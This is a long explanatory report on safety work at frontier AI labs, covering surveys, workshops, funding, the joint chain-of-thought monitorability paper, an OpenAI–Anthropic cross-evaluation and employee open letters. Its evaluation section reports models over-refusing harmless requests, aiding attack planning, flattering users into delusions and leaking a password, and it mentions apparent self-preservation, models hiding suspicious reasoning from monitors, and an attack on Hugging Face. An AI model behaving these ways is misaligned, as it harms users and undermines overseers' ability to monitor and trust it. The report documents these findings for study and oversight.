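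Olson considers spending on safety roles a "rounding error" next to what the labs spend on making their models more powerful. But her own examples make headcount look like a poor measure of results. One person was the main author of the document that tells Anthropic's Claude how to behave, and about a dozen people did most of the DeepMind protein-folding work that led to Hassabis's Nobel Prize. A small safety team could also achieve a lot if its managers listened and it had good access to models.

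### What counts of safety papers add

Papers are easier to count than people because anyone can look them up. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It found 80 papers relevant to developing AI safely, fewer than three a month for all three companies combined, and sorted them into nine approaches.

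The review found gaps in multi-agent safety, which deals with the dangers of AI systems interacting, and in "model organisms", which are models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them. DeepMind had published research on how AI systems interact, but the review left it out because it wasn't specifically about safety. Including it would have raised DeepMind's total.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear to have published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI appears to have published fewer, but it didn't necessarily do less research. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, a drop in OpenAI's papers could reflect tighter control over publication as well as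 the loss of researchers.

Paper counts also miss the work that the case for joining a lab depends on most. A safety researcher may spend a year getting a safeguard into a product, publish nothing about it, and look much less productive than a colleague who writes four papers that no developer uses. A count that ends in July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, includes that team's papers and is weak evidence of what the company does now.

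### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI experts in general have found a lot of concern about extreme risk and a lot of disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for reasons for the disagreement ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) and found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments for AI risk may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to seek them out. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the first is, lab employees who work near a safety team might be more concerned than researchers elsewhere.

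The most useful comparison is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. One version of its question about extinction asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to that version was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The same data can therefore sound alarming or reassuring, depending on which average is reported.

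*Views on AI Existential Risk* reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of this question. Before the event started, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% range. The paper gives several possible reasons for the gap, including the different wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of rapid AI progress. It also says that the audience was self-selected. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be unusually worried about it.

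These results are hard to apply to the labs for the same reason. People also choose to work at a frontier lab, some because they fear AI and want to make it safer, and others because they find it exciting and think the fears are exaggerated. So a median of 5% among AI researchers doesn't show that the typical OpenAI engineer would say 5%.

Surveys of committed safety people have the opposite problem. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled attendees at an event on existential risk. The person who ran the survey thought their views varied widely. Commenters argued about whether the respondents represented the whole field, and one listed several groups outside the circle most closely associated with the event, including one around Anthropic.

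Older studies are mainly of historical interest. *Why do Experts Disagree* mentions a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. It also mentions structured interviews in which Vael Gates asked around 100 AI experts to explain their views on risk. Interviews are better than questionnaires at revealing why people are unconcerned, but these too were with AI experts in general.

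### What lab employees have told researchers

AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has come closest to surveying the relevant staff. It invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI to answer anonymously and promised to publish a report. The survey was meant to show how staff experience risk management and what happens when they have concerns. AIWI planned to recruit respondents through verified channels to check that they worked at the labs.

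AIWI also promised not to compare or rank the companies. This gives employees less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but it also means the results can't show whether people find it easier to raise a concern at DeepMind than at OpenAI. Because employees choose whether to take part, the survey won't be statistically representative, however many respond.

*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports, based on interviews, that many current and former insiders didn't know about, understand or trust their company's internal system for reporting problems. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and none had published data on how well its system worked. The interview finding comes from a campaign for more openness, which had an interest in finding such gaps. Still, a company that trusted its own system could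 easily answer the criticism by publishing how many reports it receives and what it does about them.

Labs sometimes survey their own staff, and at least once the answers directly affected a safety judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees and concluded that the model couldn't easily do those jobs, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low.

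Asking people who use a model every day is a sensible way to learn what it can do, because they may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But 16 is a very small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random group of 16 would still have about a 5% chance (5/6 to the power of 16) of including none of them. Even a unanimous answer would therefore be compatible with a substantial minority who disagreed. The respondents also worked for the company whose model they were judging, and probably knew that a different answer would make its release harder to justify.

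Other labs say less about surveying their employees. Of the twelve developers assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only xAI mentioned staff surveys in its framework. xAI wanted its employees to predict AI progress, such as future benchmark results. Those predictions could help it prepare for dangerous capabilities, but they wouldn't show whether an engineer feels able to object to a launch.

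Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains answers that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave as companies, though it can easily be mistaken for a staff survey. On whistleblowing, OpenAI linked to its public policy, xAI said it had an unpublished policy, and Zhipu preferred not to answer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a newer questionnaire with 34 questions, nine of them about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Such answers can establish that a policy exists, and a company may get into trouble if it lies, but they can't show whether employees believe in the policy.

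### Why lab staff are hard to survey

Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees, or 20%, are very worried about its safety practices, and an outside group sends everyone a questionnaire. If 40% of the worried employees reply but only 10% of the others do, the group receives 80 answers from each side and reports that 50% of the staff are very worried. If instead the worried employees fear being identified and only 10% of them reply, while 40% of their colleagues do, the group receives 20 worried answers out of 340 and reports 6%.

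A high response rate would reduce this error, but outsiders struggle to get one because they have no list of employees to contact and can't send reminders. Signatures on open letters are even harder to interpret. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement about slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about a promotion, or never seen it.

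An employer can survey all its staff and could probably get most of them to answer. But staff may doubt that the survey is anonymous, especially in small groups. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven members, so a manager who saw results for each team could probably have guessed who had complained. The employer also decides whether to publish the results, and is more likely to publish flattering ones.

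An independent researcher could avoid most of these problems if a lab provided a complete staff list and agreed beforehand to let the researcher publish the findings. The researcher could then report the response rate, compare safety staff with other employees, and withhold results for teams so small that readers could identify their members. Asking the same questions every year would show whether people became more reluctant to raise concerns after a reorganisation or a wave of resignations.

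## How lab safety staff take part in the wider research community

Safety researchers at the labs have many colleagues in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. They meet at conferences, train newcomers, award grants and post their research online. Through these activities, lab staff can influence other companies and outsiders can influence lab staff, but a long list of events and speakers doesn't prove that either has happened.

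### Conferences

Some of the people who later led safety work at the labs were meeting before OpenAI existed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who feared what those researchers might build. DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman attended, as did Sutskever, then at Google, and Christiano, then a graduate student. Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research soon afterwards.

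The institute held another meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, with Hassabis among the speakers. Participants agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, though nobody had the power to enforce it.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs the main workshop series today, the Alignment Workshop. According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, researchers from leading labs and universities helped organise the first, an 80-person meeting in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI has since held several workshops alongside large machine-learning conferences, which makes it easier for researchers who don't specialise in safety to attend.

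More than 300 researchers attended an alignment workshop in San Diego in December 2025, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Maja Trębacz of OpenAI described how an AI model reviews every change that the company's engineers propose to its internal code. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described his company's six-month assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage. Bowman then joined a panel with David Elson of DeepMind and two people from OpenAI, Alex Beutel and Johannes Heidecke, who was running Safety Systems at the time.

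FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists eight speakers from DeepMind and none from OpenAI or Anthropic at the March 2026 event, perhaps because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Rohin Shah of ASAT told theorists that practitioners would use more of their work if it made testable predictions and took computing costs into account. His colleague Victoria Krakovna presented a method for catching scheming models. She also sat on the four-person programme committee, according to the event page, *London Alignment Workshop*.

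The London workshop was off the record unless a speaker chose otherwise. This probably let lab employees talk more frankly about problems at work, but it also means there is no public record of the conversations most likely to change someone's mind.

At a workshop in Seoul attended by nearly 200 people in July 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised a common way of testing models for danger. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports his example, in which GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a hacking test and its predecessor scored 79%. The two models looked almost equal, but the older one had used more thinking time before answering. Brown wanted labs to test models with several amounts of computing power, estimate how they would do with more, and account for thinking time before declaring a model below a danger threshold.

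Attendance alone doesn't show that the workshop had influence, but labs' response to Brown's proposal could. If OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework requires the tests he proposed, his argument may have had an effect, although he could have made it to colleagues without attending the workshop in Seoul. If Google or Anthropic adopted the idea and credited him, that would be stronger evidence of the workshop's influence.

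ControlConf, which met in London in March 2025 and in Berkeley in April 2026, is for specialists in AI control. The Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026 was free, with room for 300 people, and its speakers included Krakovna and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which helped to publicise that conference, held its own first conference in Paris in February 2025. The association tries to bring together people who study catastrophic risk and people who study harms that AI already causes.

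Effective Altruism Global is a conference series for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, often about careers, so the conferences are also a place to recruit. They include research talks too. In London in 2018, Amanda Askell presented work she had done with OpenAI's Geoffrey Irving on why AI safety needs social scientists.

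### Mentoring and money

Lab staff probably have more influence on newcomers they supervise for months than on people who hear them speak for half an hour. The largest programme for this kind of supervision is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers. According to an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS had supported 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The advertisement lists mentors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others.

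MATS's summer programme was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. MATS then added an autumn programme, from 28 September to 4 December, so that it could run three programmes a year. Autumn fellows receive $5,000 a month, housing, and $8,000 a month for computing.

MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 possible mentors from OpenAI, whose projects include overseeing coding agents and finding ways around a model's safeguards. Fellows usually work on something that fits a mentor's existing research. This gives beginners a useful problem and expert help, but a lab employee's interests also partly determine what they learn to regard as important.

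ASAT helps outsiders more informally. Shah and Farquhar report that the team advised more than 70 outside projects in two years. It also supervised outside research on model forensics, which investigates whether a model's suspicious behaviour had a malign cause. In one of ASAT's own cases, a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself had been given ambiguous instructions. The team has also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that outsiders can use to look inside Google's open Gemma 3 models without DeepMind's help.

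The labs also pay for research elsewhere:

| Programme | Started | Money | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 2023 | $10 million from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and one-year student fellowships worth $150,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | More than $10 million from four AI companies and philanthropists | Safety research and independent evaluations |
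| Alignment Project | 2025 | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | 60 projects in its first round |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 2026 | $3,850 a week for each fellow, plus computing | Nearly five months of research with OpenAI mentors |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* credits Leike, Sutskever and Mądry among the people behind the grant programme, which was open to applicants with no experience in alignment and promised decisions within four weeks. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team five months after announcing the grants. Researchers who had just received one could continue working, but the people at OpenAI best placed to use their results had left or moved to other teams.

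In other programmes, the companies have less control over who gets the money. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially managed the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which Anthropic and Microsoft also back. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose its 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

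The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is closer to the company. Its fellows work with OpenAI mentors from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. But OpenAI gives them no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026), so they can study how a released model behaves but can't examine an unreleased one or check how the company trained it. Fellows earn about $80,000 over the programme, based on the weekly rate in Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). The article also reports that they can receive up to $15,000 a month in computing.

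The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported on its dissolved safety teams. OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors and office space in a few hours, but it could have timed the announcement. In any case, temporary outside fellows can't do the work of an internal team that tests models before launch.

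### Forums and company blogs

Safety researchers often publish online before submitting a paper to a journal or conference, if they submit one at all. Many use the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for technical research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. ASAT published its August 2024 summary on the forum and now has its own newsletter. Anthropic has an Alignment Science Blog, and OpenAI has an alignment blog, where it also advertised its fellowship.

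Researchers can publish quickly on these sites and report failures that a journal might not want. When ASAT reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, other teams could learn of them before spending a year on the same method. Anyone can reply. Under ASAT's July 2026 summary, a systems integration engineer offered a complete theory of alignment and asked people to challenge it. But nobody has to review a blog post before it appears, and most of its readers already take the subject seriously.

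### The joint paper on chain of thought

In July 2025, 41 people published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which urges developers to preserve their ability to read models' reasoning and calls this ability a new and fragile opportunity. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. The rest came from other companies, nonprofits, a university and UK AISI.

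The paper relies partly on ASAT's argument that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. The argument is based on the Transformer, the design of nearly all frontier models, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't have to, but less reliably.

Several things could make a model's written reasoning less useful. If developers reward only correct answers, the model may gradually drift away from ordinary English. If they punish suspicious thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them down while behaving just as badly. New designs might let models do long calculations entirely in numbers that people can't read.

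Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. For example, a lab that found a model's reasoning becoming unreadable during training could go back to an earlier version. But the researchers accepted that a lab might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because companies might then train models to make it look harmless.

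The authors included people with power over how models are trained, such as Chen, who later reorganised OpenAI's safety teams, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's best-known critics, was another. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

DeepMind has done some of what the paper recommended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily computed measures: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It provides a prompt that lets any capable language model do the scoring. DeepMind also used its legibility research in a published safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and examined the transparency of a text model with a different design.

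The clearest link at OpenAI is Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's two lead authors. He worked at UK AISI when the paper came out and now works on monitoring AI agents at OpenAI. Reliable monitoring is also the first requirement in the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026.

It is hard to know how much of this the paper caused. ASAT had made monitoring a priority well before July 2025, and OpenAI's Bowen Baker, one of the senior authors, had already published research on it. The paper may have recorded an existing agreement between people at different labs as much as it created one. Even so, a researcher trying to stop a colleague from training on a model's reasoning can now point out that the company's research leaders signed a warning about it.

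### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested the versions sold to outside developers, and each company switched off some filters that would have interfered with the tests. To avoid serious misunderstandings, they shared their results with each other before publishing them on 27 August.

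*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent based on Claude played the users and invented difficult situations. For the main scores, it held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude graded the behaviour, usually without information identifying the model.

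GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with dangerous requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Sometimes the simulated user had to try again or give a flimsy excuse, but a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests. But it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

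Models from both companies flattered users too much and sometimes encouraged delusions. Even o3, which did best on this problem overall, failed in one conversation with a simulated cancer patient who believed her doctor was poisoning her. It gave detailed advice on gathering evidence and never suggested she might need help with her mental health.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models answered more of these questions but made more mistakes.

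One failure would have been hard to find from a score alone. Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password and wrote in its reasoning that it should not fall for the trick, but then revealed the password while explaining its decision to the user.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published results that made their own models look bad, and Anthropic praised a competitor's models, which makes their reports more credible. But the exercise was easier than a real safety dispute because the models were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Neither company presented its results as a precise ranking.

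OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, was much better on flattery and misuse. The exercise can't have contributed much to this, because GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests and OpenAI was already working on those problems. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched OpenAI's existing priorities. Anthropic said that it had learned from the results about weaknesses in its own models and had improved its tools by testing OpenAI's models.

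The tools may matter more. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source program that automates audits like the ones it ran on OpenAI's models. DeepMind's ASAT has since built its own auditing program, Gram, on Petri, with more realistic situations and a narrower focus on sabotage. DeepMind took no part in the 2025 exercise, but its staff now use a competitor's method, which is better evidence of influence between labs than a shared panel.

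### What the companies keep back

Companies decide how much of their safety research outsiders see. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on testing alignment takes place inside companies, which publish it after long delays or not at all. Shah and Farquhar say that most of ASAT's work on safeguards is unpublished. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a filter catches attackers would help them avoid it.

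Other restrictions protect the company's business or reputation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication checks and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. An employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, and had blocked another, about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind said the company didn't suppress papers about security flaws. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the appearance of retaliation by agreeing in advance to publish each other's failures.

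Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, had left that year and warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was being drawn away from rigorous research and towards advocacy for the company. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world.

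Cunningham's experience resembles Kokotajlo's earlier complaint about a "chilling effect" on research into AGI risks, but Cunningham studied jobs and the economy, so his case doesn't show what happens to a paper on loss of control. Limits on publishing could also affect which projects researchers start, because few want to spend a year on a paper their employer may not let them publish. Staff also face limits on what they can share privately, and some have lost their jobs after disputes over what they shared with outsiders.

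### A small community that depends on the labs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how the field decides what counts as knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism and earlier work on existential risk, and say these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In a summary of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Ahmed argues that the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused. Its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so they can influence public debate from all three.

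Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's bad habits, but may also have lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual world outside universities.

The careers of people in this section support part of the criticism. Krakovna helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference. She now works at DeepMind, helps choose speakers for workshops and co-wrote the monitorability paper. Korbak has worked at Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenAI. MATS relies on mentors from the labs and says its alumni co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI uses as an outside tester. None of this is improper, but a young researcher may hesitate to offend a company that could mentor, fund and later employ them.

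When 41 authors from many organisations write a joint statement, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, because many of them have worked together, read the same forums and heard the same arguments.

Defenders can reply that a new field is bound to be small, and that people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Critics also get a hearing within the field. At the London workshop, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and UK AISI argued that research on scheming might be misleading because its methods were circular. He compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute told the same audience that the field had neglected threats to democracy and needed more independent work from universities.

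Funding can bring new people into safety research as well as create dependence. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its first grants went to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Many of them have careers that don't depend on a frontier lab. They can test some claims themselves on models they can obtain, such as the claim that models struggle to hide their reasoning on hard tasks. For claims about unreleased models or unpublished tests, they still have to trust the lab's employees.

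## Open letters and organising by lab employees

Lab employees have sometimes written open letters when they couldn't get what they wanted from their managers in private, and some at Google DeepMind have sought union recognition. In the main campaigns since 2023, employees have tried to influence their own companies, state officials and the US government.

| Campaign | Demand | Support | What followed |
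|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Altman | More than 700 signatures | Altman returned and most directors left |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Staff should be free to report risks | 13 signatures | OpenAI welcomed debate and pointed to its hotline |
| Letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | California's governor should sign a safety bill | More than 100 signatures | He vetoed it |
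| Not For Private Gain, April 2025 | Two attorneys general should stop OpenAI's restructuring | More than 30 signatures, nine from former staff | The restructuring went ahead with conditions |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse some military uses | Almost 1,000 signatures | Google made a military deal that worried staff |
| DeepMind union drive, May 2026 | Google should recognise two unions | A bid covering about 1,000 staff | Google refused but agreed to mediated talks |
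| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US should help make it possible to slow AI down | 1,134 signatures at launch, 1,324 by 2 August | A voluntary accord on safety checks, with no limit on speed |

### Letters about OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal.

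None of the later campaigns won so much so quickly. The signers could have wrecked the company by leaving, and they had less to fear from doing so because jobs were waiting for them at Microsoft. But the letter is poor evidence of what they thought about safety. Platformer pointed out that Altman's commercial plans would make employees' shares worth millions. Anyone who refused to sign when nine in ten colleagues had signed would also have been conspicuous. The letter also weakened the board, which was the only body that could overrule Altman. Any director who later thought of dismissing him for neglecting safety had to consider whether the staff would resign.

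In June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

The signers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public, and they asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away pay they had already earned. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Finally, they would not retaliate against people who revealed confidential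 information about risks after other channels had failed. The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee could decide that the other channels had failed while managers thought they were still dealing with the complaint.

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and it had set up an anonymous hotline. It had already promised to drop some terms that kept former employees from criticising it. Platformer thought the complaints lacked substance. The only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers could answer that the agreements they were protesting against stopped them from saying more. California's SB 53 later made part of the second principle law by requiring large developers to give some safety staff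 an anonymous internal channel.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. After OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to politicians that they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

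The Not For Private Gain campaign's April 2025 letter on OpenAI's restructuring had a better result. The plan at the time would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. According to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, more than 30 people asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Nine were former OpenAI employees, who all signed by name. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

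OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be strengthened, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which has a similar corporate form. The campaign pointed out that none of the former employees who signed the letter worked there. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and the attorneys general later obtained the concessions that strengthened its safety committee. The former employees weren't solely responsible for this outcome, since Musk was suing and a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked for a halt to the plan. But the former employees had appealed to officials who could already block the plan, so OpenAI had to take the objections seriously.

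### Military contracts and the union drive at DeepMind

Google staff have changed the company's military policy before. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build technology designed to cause harm. In February 2025 it dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance.

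DeepMind employees began objecting before the ban ended. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations, Time magazine reported that August.

The protest spread to OpenAI in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to do the same. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

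The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They verified signatures but let people withhold their names from the public. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total had reached almost 1,000. By then Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

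Google later made its own deal. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) said staff feared it could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. In early May 2026 the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind in Britain and gave it ten working days to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover about 1,000 staff connected with the London office. That figure counts everyone the unions want to represent, not just those who had joined. A DeepMind spokesperson said there had been no vote to unionise.

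The staff behind the bid want Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. On 19 May DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* predicted a formal ballot "in the coming months".

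Even a successful ballot might not give staff a say over military work. DeepMind told AFP that it had declined to bargain collectively "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the subjects that British law requires an employer to negotiate with a union it has been forced to recognise, and they don't include weapons contracts. Unlike a letter, though, a union has officers whom management must meet, and it continues to exist after press coverage fades.

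### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools, both technical and political, for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

The signers feared that AI would soon do most of the research that improves AI. Each model could then help build a better one faster than people could check either of them, a process called recursive self-improvement. The signers wrote that society might need to "buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't describe the tools they wanted, which might include a way for governments to verify how much computing power a lab is using for automated research,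 and an agreement on who decides when everyone must slow down.

Anthropic had made a similar argument on 4 June. In a post described by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

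The July signers replaced "pause" with "pace". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this was one reason so many people could sign. They could support preparing to slow down without agreeing that the time had come or endorsing any particular account of how AI might kill people. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause".

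Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So although the statement was partly a protest by worried employees, it also expressed a position that OpenAI was happy for them to take.

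### Who signed, and what they meant

The list published on the first day had 1,134 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy saved that evening, shows 533 signers working at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which leaves 18 at other companies. The total passed 1,200 the next day and reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

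Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) were anonymous to the public. The organisers knew who at least some signers were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred to print his pseudonym.

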